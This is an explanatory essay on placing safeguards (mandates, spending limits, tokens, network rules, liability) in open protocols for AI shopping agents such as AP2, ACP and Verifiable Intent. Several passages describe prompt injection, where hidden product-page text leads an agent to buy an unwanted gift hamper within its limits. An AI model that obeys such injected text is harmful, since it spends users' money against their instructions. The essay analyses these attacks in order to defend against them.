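# Where safeguards belong in open protocols for AI agent commerce

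## How an AI agent's purchase travels through the protocols

In agentic commerce, AI systems buy goods and services on behalf of a person or a company. Such a system, called a shopping agent, takes an instruction in ordinary language, finds products, assembles an order and pays for it. The agent, the shop, the wallet and the bank usually belong to different companies, so the industry has been writing open protocols to connect them. These are public rules for the messages between the companies' systems, and any company may implement them. A protocol's published text, called its specification, sets out what every conforming implementation must, should or may do.

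Card payments and web shops were built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which introduces one of the new protocols, lists what becomes uncertain when software makes the purchase: whether the user authorized it, whether the order reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. A safeguard is any check, limit, record or rule meant to prevent or repair a harmful purchase. Several companies handle each order, and most safeguards could be placed with more than one of them.

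### One grocery order, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked. The agent may spend up to $300 a month on groceries, with no order above $80, and only at shops the user has approved. AP2 is a good protocol for tracing these purchases because its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, specifies who must check what. It defines five roles: the shopping agent, trusted surface, merchant, credential provider and merchant's payment processor. A card payment also involves the card network and the bank that issued the card.

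The agent first turns the instruction into a draft mandate, a record of what the user authorises. It passes the draft to the trusted surface, a screen with no language model behind it, where the user reads the limits and signs them. The user can see all the terms there and refuse any of them. This may be the last time the user is asked for approval, because the agent can shop without the user present once the mandate is signed.

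The agent then searches the approved shops and fills a basket with, say, $74 of rice, vegetables and coffee. It sees more than any other party, because it has the user's instruction, the limits, the product pages and the rival offers. It can refuse a bad deal, but it is also the party that a dishonest product page can mislead. The merchant replies with a signed statement of the items and prices. The merchant knows its own stock and the delivery address but little else about the user, because under AP2 the agent may disclose only the limits relevant to the order. The merchant must check the order against those limits and reject it if it does not comply.

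To pay, the agent requests a payment token from a credential provider, which holds the user's payment method. The token replaces the card details and works only within set restrictions. The credential provider receives the payment half of the mandate, which contains the amount, the payment method and a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. The provider can therefore block a charge of $92, but it cannot tell from the hash whether the $74 went on rice or on gift cards.

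The agent then returns to the merchant with the token. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and sends the charge through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer can compare the charge with everything else on the account and decline it, though it too normally sees only the shop and the total, not the items bought. If it approves, the shop packs the order and signed receipts go back to the agent and the credential provider. Settlement, the movement of money between the banks, usually follows a day or more later. If the groceries never arrive, the user can dispute the payment and ask for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's side.

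The agent is the only party certain to have the instruction, the basket and its own running total for the month in one place, but it is also the least dependable checker. The AP2 specification treats "the Agent itself" as "a potential attacker". It requires every validation step to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that gives the same answer each time, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers' agents. The specification also allows one company to play several roles, or all five. If the same firm runs the agent, the wallet and the approval screen, only two of the checks may be independent.

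### The protocols by job

No single protocol covers an AI agent's whole purchase. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes the protocols as a stack rather than rivals in a standards war, and advises merchants not to wait for one to win.

The bottom layer consists of two general-purpose protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI model to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks. The Linux Foundation has hosted it since Google donated it in 2025.

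Two main protocols compete to handle checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Stripe and OpenAI developed and maintain, lets an agent open and complete a checkout at a shop while the shop remains the legal seller. According to *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the project's own site, a business can accept or decline orders by agent or by transaction. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google leads, covers the process from product search to delivery tracking. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining UCP* that without a shared standard, every assistant needs its own connection to every shop. Ten assistants and a thousand shops would need ten thousand connections, but only about a thousand implementations if they shared one standard.

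AP2 is designed to establish what the user agreed to, which neither checkout protocol does by itself. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are now standardising it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly ties an agent's action to the consumer's explicit consent.

Shops also want to know what kind of visitor they are dealing with. In a talk for Nordic merchants, published as *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments consultant David Birch (2026) reduces this to three questions: which agent is calling, whom it acts for, and whether that person really told it to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps with the first question by letting a merchant tell a verified agent from an unknown bot. Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is drafting, has automated visitors sign their web requests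 so that a site can check who operates them.

Finally, the payment rail moves the money. Cards run under the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Card payments are "pull" payments, in which the merchant's side requests the money. Bank transfer schemes use "push" payments, in which the payer's side sends it. These schemes include India's UPI, run by the National Payments Corporation of India, and Brazil's Pix, which belongs to the country's central bank. AP2 started with cards and has the transfer schemes on its roadmap. x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase that the x402 Foundation now maintains, lets software pay for a web request immediately, typically in digital currency.

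In October 2026, a group including Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the customer-service agent maker Sierra announced another open standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Poppy deals with whether, and how far, a customer has allowed an agent to act on their account at a given business, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), which also predicts that some of the current protocols will merge or fade.

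### What can go wrong, and where to stop it

The grocery order can do harm in three quite different ways.

Fraud is the familiar problem, in which someone lies about who they are or what they will deliver. A thief could get hold of the payment token and place an order to a different address, or a fake shop could take the $74 and send nothing.

An agent can overspend without anyone acting maliciously. Suppose it mistakes a delayed confirmation for a failed order and keeps reordering until it has bought five $74 baskets, for a total of $370. Each basket is under the $80 limit and comes from an approved shop, so a check that considers one order at a time would pass all five.

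Manipulation is harder to see from outside. An approved shop, or someone who can post a review there, hides text on a product page telling the agent that this household always wants the $60 gift hamper. Engineers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it to make the system depart from its user's instructions. The agent buys the hamper with genuine authority and within every numerical limit. Signatures and spending caps don't help much here, because the problem is the agent's choice of what to buy, and nothing about the payment is false.

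Safeguards against these harms can be placed in the specification, in network rules, on the platform or in the agent itself. In the specification, the $80 limit becomes a field in the mandate that every credential provider must compare with the charge. Network rules are the contract terms that a payment network imposes on its members. A card network could use them to require the same comparison and fine members that skip it, which a specification cannot do. Networks already use this kind of leverage. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents may transact.

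A platform (the company that runs the agent, wallet or marketplace) could introduce a rule overnight that blocks any payment above $80, but the rule would cover only its own users. Platforms also control which shops can take part. A shop that implements *Agentic Commerce Protocol* must still apply to OpenAI to get into ChatGPT. Finally, the agent can include the limit in its instructions to the model. This takes little work and is flexible enough to cover wishes that no field in a mandate expresses, such as "nothing we already have in the cupboard". However, the limit fails if someone persuades the model to ignore it.

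The choice of where to put each safeguard matters much more in an open protocol than it would if one company controlled every agent, wallet and till. That company could put each check wherever was easiest and release it everywhere at once. ACP's Apache 2.0 licence lets any business implement the protocol, but Stripe and OpenAI can't make a merchant adopt a new requirement they publish. Many safeguards also need both ends to cooperate. For example, a signed limit does little if the party that receives it never checks it.

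Making every safeguard in the specification mandatory would create more work for even the smallest shops, and shops have already been slow to join. In early September 2026, Rijo put the number of sites that had adopted UCP at 26. But if a safeguard is optional, one shop may enforce a user's limits while another ignores them. AP2 takes a middle course. It requires the mandate to be checked but leaves outside its scope how parties should resolve disputes and how long they should keep the evidence.

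### How much agents buy in late 2026

The large growth figures for AI shopping mostly describe human shoppers. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% from the year before, but Adobe counts consumers who click a link, not orders that agents place.

Forter, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, counts agents' orders across its own merchant network. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders during the Thanksgiving shopping week as in the 2025 peak season. Those orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Food delivery orders over the autumn averaged $119, so the user's $80 limit is fairly cautious.

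A multiple like 197 mostly reflects how little agents bought a year ago. Their share of all online buying is still tiny. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports research Mastercard cited in July that found agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. In October, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, still called the business "very small" next to the rest of Visa's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports an estimate by Ndidi Oteh, head of the consultancy Accenture Song, that agents account for under 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could reach 10% next year.

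Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on September 8, between the July figure and the November one. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in about six weeks, and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment partner, to raise credit limits in the first week.

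Muse also changed the route that agent purchases take. It fills in the forms and pays on the shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would, instead of using a checkout protocol. Grok does the same. Such agents placed 15% of the agent orders that Forter recorded in the week of September 7 and 80% in the week of November 23, when Muse alone placed 53%. The remaining 20% that week came from ChatGPT through ACP and Google through UCP. Forter's merchants are not the whole market, but the shift is too large for that to explain it.

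When an agent orders groceries through a shop's normal web page, the order need not carry a mandate for the merchant to verify, and the merchant may not know that an agent placed it. The remaining safeguards are those of the platform, the card network and the issuer, plus any the agent applies itself. This may change. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate sites like humans, and Meta is helping to write the Personal Agent Protocol with that shift in mind.

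AP2 sets no amount above which a person must approve a purchase. Unless the user has signed limits in advance, they have to approve the exact order and its payment. With signed limits, the agent may complete any order that fits them, so it can buy the $74 basket unattended but must go back to the user for a $92 basket or a new shop. Outside AP2, the decision falls largely to platforms and their users. Under the plan that OpenAI and Visa announced in 2026, users set their own spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, doubts that people will keep approving every purchase, and suggested that after a thousand purchases the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

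## How to decide where a safeguard belongs

Network engineers have debated since at least the early 1980s which jobs a shared system should do and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Lawyers and economists have a similar debate about who should pay when something goes wrong. Some of these arguments need adjusting before they fit a payment protocol for shopping agents, but together they give a reasonable way to decide whether a safeguard belongs in the specification, the network rules, the platform or the agent.

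### The end-to-end argument

Suppose a program has to copy a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk without damaging it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) list what can go wrong. A's disk may return bad data. Software or memory on either machine may garble the file during copying. The network may lose, change or repeat a packet, one of the small pieces the file is sent in. Either machine may crash partway through.

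Saltzer and colleagues recommend one check at the end of the transfer rather than a separate guard on each step. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, computer B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the program tries again from the beginning.

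Even if engineers made the network perfectly reliable, the program would still need its checksum to catch bad disks, faulty memory and software errors. It would only have to retry less often, because packets would no longer go missing. The general argument is that the network cannot do a job completely when only the programs at the two ends have the information needed to do it.

Programmers at M.I.T. forgot this when they relied on a network that checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its local networks. They assumed that their transfers were safe, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

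Saltzer and colleagues allow an exception for performance. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. A program that checked only at the end would almost never finish sending the larger file, so the network should catch most losses itself. It needn't catch them all, because the final check will find the rest. But handling losses in the network adds overhead for every program, including those that don't need it, and the network may do the job less efficiently because it has less information than the programs do.

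A card network is in roughly the same position as the network between A and B. The issuer can confirm that a $74 charge comes from a valid card, but it can't tell whether the household needed more coffee, and it can't easily spot the agent that kept reordering after a delayed confirmation. Saltzer and colleagues observe that a network can discard its own duplicates, but requests that a program repeats by mistake look like different messages. Only software with information about what the program was meant to do can recognise them as duplicates.

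Unlike a failed file transfer, which wastes a little time, a bad purchase may lose money that nobody gets back, and trying again makes the loss worse. An early check is therefore worth having for its own sake, even if it stops only most bad payments.

Where a safeguard belongs also depends on who or what counts as an end. During a phone call, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound rather than delay it, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more. For this reason, Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule. In agentic commerce, the end could be the agent or the person behind it. Treating the person as the end seems better, since the person will use the groceries. The agent is then an intermediary, so its approval of the basket can't be the final check.

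Credential providers are harder to place because the 1984 paper has only two parts, the communication system and everything else. Clark and Blumenthal point out in *The end-to-end argument and application design* that the 1984 paper does not directly address applications with servers between the users.

### When the ends can't be trusted

The file-transfer example assumes that A and B both want the copy to succeed. Blumenthal and Clark (2001) argue in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that this assumption no longer held. Spammers and attackers had joined the internet, and some users no longer trusted their own software, which could act as a "double agent" by passing information about them to marketers. A shopping agent makes that worry more serious because it can spend the user's money.

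One of their examples resembles the problem of spending limits. Some players of online games alter the software on their own computers to cheat. The game's designers can add cheat detection to every copy of the game, or route play through a central server and check it there. A player who can alter the game can presumably alter the detector too, which favours the server. Likewise, an $80 limit that only the agent checks gives little protection once someone has taken over the agent.

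According to Blumenthal and Clark, traffic must pass through a checkpoint in the middle, and the checkpoint must be able to read enough of it to make a decision. The credential provider meets the first condition, because an AP2 payment can't proceed without its token. It meets the second only in part, because it can't see the basket.

Blumenthal and Clark also discuss third parties that both sides trust, which can vouch for someone's identity or confirm that a transaction is in proper form, much as a notary does. The longer the gap between such a check and the transaction, the less reliable the check tends to be. Card authorisation avoids most of this problem by checking during the sale, but a mandate doesn't, since a user who signed it in March may want something else by June.

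Safeguards can also be non-technical. Blumenthal and Clark, for example, count law as a remedy outside the network. Engineers can examine a technical safeguard and know in advance what it will do, but lawsuits and chargebacks usually come after the harm. The prospect of them may still deter people.

### Shared machinery, separate choices

The designers of Hydra, an experimental operating system at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with a related problem in the 1970s. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) describes a core that supplied general ways to protect files and other objects from improper use, while programs outside the core could decide who was allowed to do what. Engineers call this separating mechanism from policy. This separation let people try a new policy without changing the core, where a mistake could crash the whole machine.

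In the grocery example, the mechanism is a mandate field for the maximum amount, plus the rule that verifiers must compare it with the charge. The policy is the $80 limit, which the user can raise to $100 without any company updating its software. But the mechanism also limits which policies other companies can enforce. If a specification has a field for price but none for refund terms, they can enforce the user's wishes about price but not about refunds. *Security Mechanisms for the Internet* (Bellovin et al., 2003) makes the related point that if a security problem is inherent in a protocol, no implementation can prevent it.

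When the parties to a system want incompatible things, *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) recommends designs that allow different outcomes in different places, so that the parties can pursue their dispute within the system instead of breaking it. It also recommends keeping unrelated disputes in separate parts of the design. One such dispute is whether shops may turn agents away. ACP leaves the choice to each business, so a grocer and an airline can choose differently. If a protocol forced every shop to admit every agent, the shops that objected would probably find another way to block them. But even when a protocol leaves a choice open, a platform that sets the default will often make that choice for the user.

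The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) distinguishes between security that implementers must build and security that people must use. At a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, its members agreed that its standards should use the best security available, regardless of national policies. According to *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002), this came to mean that every implementation must include strong security, but whoever deploys it may switch it off, for example to gain speed on a closed company network. The features are required even there because protocols meant for protected settings tend to end up on the open internet, and by then it is too late to add them.

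This makes sense when the party that turns off the safeguard also takes the risk, but in payments these are often different parties. If a merchant could stop checking spending limits to win more sales, its customers would bear much of the risk. When a safeguard protects someone else, the specification should require its use or let the person it protects decide whether to turn it off. AP2's mandatory check of the $80 limit follows this rule.

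### Who should pay when a safeguard fails

The engineering arguments help to find a party that could provide a safeguard, but they give that party no reason to bother.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares cash-machine fraud across countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails.

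Anderson notes that digital signature laws moved the risk of forgery from the bank, which had built the system and relied on the signature, to the person who had supposedly signed. Mandates could shift the same risk to users if network rules treated a signature as conclusive even when a thief had signed with the user's phone.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out a rule for assigning losses from accidents, which *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises. In cases such as accidents and pollution, economic efficiency suggests putting the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, and it need not be the party most to blame. If nobody knows who it is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily bargain with the party that could prevent the harm. A card network is a plausible candidate,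 since its rules already apply to the banks on both sides of a sale. Calabresi and Melamed add that a society may care about who ends up richer or poorer as well as about efficiency.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's objection that technological change makes the cheapest avoider too hard to identify. Rizzo preferred strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, because courts then have fewer such questions to settle. The objection has some force here, because the cheapest place to catch a manipulated agent may be the AI model this year and the shop's product listings next year, and network rules would have to change accordingly.

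Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* combines Anderson's point with Calabresi's and looks for evidence in crime reports to the FBI. In 2023, people reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud and phishing, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries usually are not, such as investment scams and fake invoices.

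Liability can't explain all of that difference, because the crimes are so different. The average loss per report was about $1,600 where intermediaries usually pay and $38,000 where they don't. The trend is somewhat better evidence that liability matters. From 2021 to 2023, losses fell by almost a third in the categories where intermediaries are usually liable and rose by more than 70% in the others. But investment scams account for about two-thirds of that rise, and they may have grown for reasons that have little to do with who pays.

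Moore also describes falling for a fake payment request for $789.99 on PayPal. PayPal closed the dispute within 18 minutes and found "no unauthorized use". That was true, since Moore had approved the payment, but it didn't address the complaint that the request was a scam. Users whose agents buy the wrong thing within their limits could easily get the same answer. Moore is less sure that liability helps when the intermediary can't see what is happening, as when a money-transfer company doesn't know what a payment is for.

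### Five tests

For any proposed safeguard, these arguments suggest five questions:

1. Who has the information? A check is only as good as what the checker knows about the order and the user's wishes.
2. Who can stop the act? The party has to be in a position to block the purchase, and an attacker must not be able to switch its check off.
3. Who bears the loss? If the loss falls on someone else, the party making the check has little reason to do it well.
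4. Must separate parties interpret the safeguard identically? Email authentication, for instance, works only if the sending and receiving servers follow the same format.
5. How often must it change? A change to an open specification has to reach every company that implemented it.

The questions about information and stopping help to decide which party should be responsible for a safeguard. The question about loss mainly concerns network rules. The best reason to put a safeguard in the specification is that everyone must interpret it the same way, while the best reason to leave it out is that it changes often.

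If a user sets a rule of "no order above $80", the agent, merchant, credential provider and issuer can all see the total. The credential provider can refuse to release a token and the issuer can decline the charge, and neither has to rely on the agent's honesty. If a $92 order gets through, the user is the one who loses money at first, so network rules may need to pressure the credential provider to take the check seriously.

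The parties do have to agree on what the $80 limit covers. Suppose the basket costs $78 and delivery costs $4. A merchant that checks only the basket will accept the order, but a credential provider that checks the whole charge will refuse it. The specification should therefore define the total, including how to treat tax, delivery and tips. That definition should rarely need to change, even if the user changes the limit every month. So the specification should contain the field and its meaning, the user should set the limit, and the credential provider should enforce it. The agent should check the limit too, so that no one processes baskets that are bound to fail. Saltzer and colleagues justify early checks in the same way.

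The other instruction, "nothing non-refundable without asking me", comes from *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered, so checking the authorisation or the delivery would find nothing wrong. Wagman would like mandates to record such instructions along with price limits.

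If the grocery user adds this condition, the information needed to apply it is split between the shop and the agent. The shop knows its refund terms, but the agent has the best chance of working out which purchases the user had in mind, probably the $60 gift hamper or a year's delivery pass. The user is unlikely to want to be asked about every lettuce, even at a shop that doesn't take back fresh food. The issuer normally sees neither the terms nor the items.

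The agent can pause and ask, but it might not if it has been manipulated. The merchant can refuse the order if the agent discloses the condition, but it would lose a sale that the customer can't reverse. If neither acts, the user has to keep the hamper.

The only part of the instruction that needs a shared definition is what counts as refundable. A shop might offer store credit, charge a fee for returns or allow cancellation for a day, and the other parties have to know whether each of these qualifies. They don't have to agree on how much the user cares about refunds. Refund terms also vary by shop, product and country, and they change far more often than the meaning of a total.

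### Where the tests conflict

The agent is the better place to check the refund condition under the information test, but it can't be the only safeguard under the stopping test. The merchant could sign a statement that the order is or isn't refundable and share only that statement with the credential provider. If the order isn't refundable, the provider would withhold the token until the user approves on the trusted surface, even if the agent fails to ask. Showing the provider the whole basket would also let it check, but a company that needs to know only about payment would then learn what the household eats. The agent still has to judge whether the question is worth asking, because the provider can't.

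The merchant is the best source for the statement but also has a motive to get it wrong. A signature makes a false statement easier to prove later, but not costly to the merchant. Network rules could make it costly by charging the loss to any merchant that misdescribes its terms, much as card networks moved some counterfeit-card losses onto whichever side had not adopted chips. The protocol's drafters are unlikely to settle this themselves because, as Wagman observes, all the participants benefit when systems work together, but each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

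A safeguard is harder to place when every verifier must interpret it the same way but its terms change often. For example, if the specification contains a fixed list of refund terms, shops will soon invent others. If it allows free text, verifiers will interpret it differently, and any that use a language model to read it become open to prompt injection. A workable compromise is to define the field in the specification, keep the permitted values in a separate register, and require verifiers to treat any unfamiliar value as non-refundable. Users would then get some unnecessary approval requests, and too many would teach them to approve without reading.

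When the tests conflict, it makes sense to start with who has the information and who can stop the purchase, because these are hard to change, whereas a contract can reassign a loss. A card network can make an issuer pay for every unwanted hamper, but the issuer still won't know which hampers were unwanted. The party that can prevent a loss should usually bear it. Small shops complicate this, because a corner grocer may be able to state its refund terms correctly at the lowest cost but also be the least able to absorb a penalty for a mistake. Calabresi and Melamed would call that a question of distribution, which the least-cost rule can't resolve.

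## Proving what the user authorised

An $80 limit protects the user only if the companies handling the payment can tell that the user set it and that the order falls within it. AP2 gives them two linked mandates as evidence. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and, in some cases, the card network.

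### One order, two mandates

The simpler case is a user who has a phone in hand and wants to approve a $70 grocery order personally. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes through six steps:

1. The merchant lists the items, prices and total in a checkout record and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed record, and the payment mandate also names the shop, the amount and the card.
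3. The trusted surface shows the user both drafts and signs them once the user approves.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the checkout mandate and the token to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches its latest version of the order.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order before it takes the money.

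The hash links the payment to the basket without revealing the basket's contents to everyone. A credential provider could still try to work out the contents by hashing likely baskets until one matched. AP2 guards against this by requiring merchants to use a type of signature with a random element, so identical baskets produce different hashes.

If someone changes the order from $70 to $75 after the user has signed, at least one of the checks should fail. Changing the merchant's record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the checkout mandate, so the merchant has to reject the order. If the agent changes the amount in the payment mandate, the user's signature is no longer valid for it, and the credential provider has to refuse the token. A dishonest merchant could skip its own check and ask for $75 anyway, but the processor still has to compare the token with the payment the user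 approved. The hash also reveals if one item has been swapped for another at the same price.

None of this helps if the order was wrong before the user signed it. Perhaps the user wanted ground coffee and the agent picked whole beans at the same price. The merchant signs an accurate record of the beans, the hashes match and the $70 charge goes through. The user could have caught the mistake only on the approval screen.

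The screen therefore has to show exactly what the user is signing. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the wallet the mandates for signature and, separately, the text for the screen, which includes the shop's name and a table of items. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user what the mandates contain, so a careful wallet would compare the two. A wallet that displayed the agent's text without checking it could show ground coffee when the mandates were for a gift hamper.

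Verifiers also need a reason to trust the signature, and AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, a bank or other issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet that holds it signs the mandates. Any verifier that trusts the issuer can then accept mandates for whichever agent the user picks. In the second, the agent's company runs the approval screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but each verifier has to decide which agent companies to trust, and the signature shows only that the company says the user agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep the key out of the agent's reach, but outsiders can't easily confirm that it does.

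### Signing limits instead of an order

If the agent will shop while the user is at work, the user has no finished order to sign beforehand. The user instead signs open mandates, which contain limits and identify the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent has assembled a $74 basket, it uses that key to sign closed mandates for the exact order and sends them with the user's open ones. The credential provider checks that the user authorised this key and that $74 is within the limit. The merchant checks the goods in the same way.

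AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on a payment's amount, method and date, and on which merchants may receive it. It also defines a total budget, which raises further problems because someone has to keep track of the spending. The amount limit is in the payment half, which the merchant doesn't normally receive. This has a side benefit, since a merchant that knew the user would accept anything up to $80 might raise its price towards that limit.

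The agent reveals to each shop only that shop's entry in the list of approved shops. AP2 stores each entry as a hash with random data mixed in, so nobody can guess the name behind it.

Changing the order from $70 to $75 has a different result here. The merchant still rejects the old closed mandate, but the agent can then sign a new one for $75 without asking anyone, because the user signed a limit of $80 and so accepted any lower price in advance.

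A limit to "groceries" is harder to enforce than a limit on price. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the goods: which merchants may sell them and which items the order must contain. The item limit is a list of acceptable product IDs with quantities, which suits an order for a particular shoe in a particular size. But the basket must fill every line on the list and contain nothing else, so the limit can't express "whatever vegetables are cheap this week". AP2 has no built-in limit for groceries in general. The list of approved merchants has to stand in for one, and that doesn't work if an approved grocer also sells hampers.

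The user and the merchant can each still catch a misunderstanding. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first repeat back to the user its understanding of what to buy. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the mandate doesn't name a specific product, can also require the user to come back and confirm. Grocers will see many such mandates, and they will have to decide whether avoiding a possible complaint is worth interrupting the sale.

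AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so the limits only cap the damage that a manipulated agent can do. One way to protect the agent's key is to have ordinary code, not the language model, check each closed mandate before signing it. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. That advice is sensible for buying a single pair of shoes but awkward for a standing grocery order. A mandate that lasts for months would be more convenient, but a manipulated agent could misuse it throughout that time.

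### Where other systems put the limit

ACP's payment token contains less information and requires less of the merchant. The user approves a purchase in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the payment details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The provider returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. The provider keeps the payment details and enforces the allowance.

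For the $70 order, the allowance would be $70, so a $75 charge would fail, as it does under AP2. But the token refers to the checkout session by an ID, not by a hash of its contents. If someone swapped the coffee for another item at the same price, the token wouldn't show the change. OpenAI's request also has no dedicated field for the user's signature, so the payment provider has to trust OpenAI that the user approved. That may be enough for two companies with a contract, but it gives an outsider no evidence to check.

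Stripe makes a token of this kind, called a shared payment token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent's side sets the maximum amount, the expiry and the seller. If the maximum is $25, the chosen seller can charge up to that amount and no other seller can use the token. The agent's side can also revoke the token at any time. Stripe may show the seller risk scores, such as the likelihood that the card is stolen, but the seller decides whether to go ahead. Stripe enforces the $25 cap but doesn't check whether the user would have agreed to it, so the token would still work if the agent's company ignored the user's own limit when it set the cap.

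Verifiable Intent is much closer to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2 (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of up to three signatures. The credential provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, for the user's device. The device signs the user's limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final order and payment, which stay valid for about five minutes, and sends the payment part to the card network and the order to the merchant. If the user approves an exact order instead, that approval lasts about 15 minutes and the agent only forwards it. Our grocery user would have to sign again at least every 30 days, which seems reasonable for a household budget.

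Under Verifiable Intent, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. Fourez mentions buying an item "in the right size" as a typical request to an agent. A verifier could enforce the size only if the user's list of allowed items had a separate entry for each size.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 and describes it as the first wallet that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Each time, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or something similar (Pogorelec, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The card network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the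 user approves. The number works in existing checkouts, so the shop doesn't have to verify a mandate, although its fraud filters may still reject the order.

The table shows who would enforce each part of the grocery instruction.

| Part of the instruction | AP2 | ACP token | Verifiable Intent | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order above $80 | Credential provider, and the network if it takes part | OpenAI sets the cap for each order; the payment provider enforces it | Card network | User, at approval |
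| Approved shops only | Merchant and credential provider | OpenAI picks the shop; the payment provider enforces it | Merchant and card network | User, at approval |
| No change to the basket after signing | Merchant, by comparing hashes | Nobody, through the token alone | Merchant, by comparing hashes | User sees the items before paying |
| Groceries only | Merchant, if the user listed product IDs | Nobody | Merchant, if the user listed the items | User, at approval |

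### Why SET lost to the web form

Visa and Mastercard set out to prove much the same things in the 1990s. Their protocol, Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), which reached version 1.0 in 1997, linked an order to its payment with what its designers called a dual signature. The customer's software hashed the order and the payment details separately, joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it:

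signature = Sign(H(H(payment) + H(order)))

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means placing one hash after the other. The merchant received the order and the hash of the payment details. The bank's side received the payment details and the hash of the order. Each could recompute the combined hash and check the signature to confirm that the order and payment details belonged together, without the merchant needing the card number or the bank seeing what was bought. AP2 achieves a similar separation by putting the hash of the order in both mandates.

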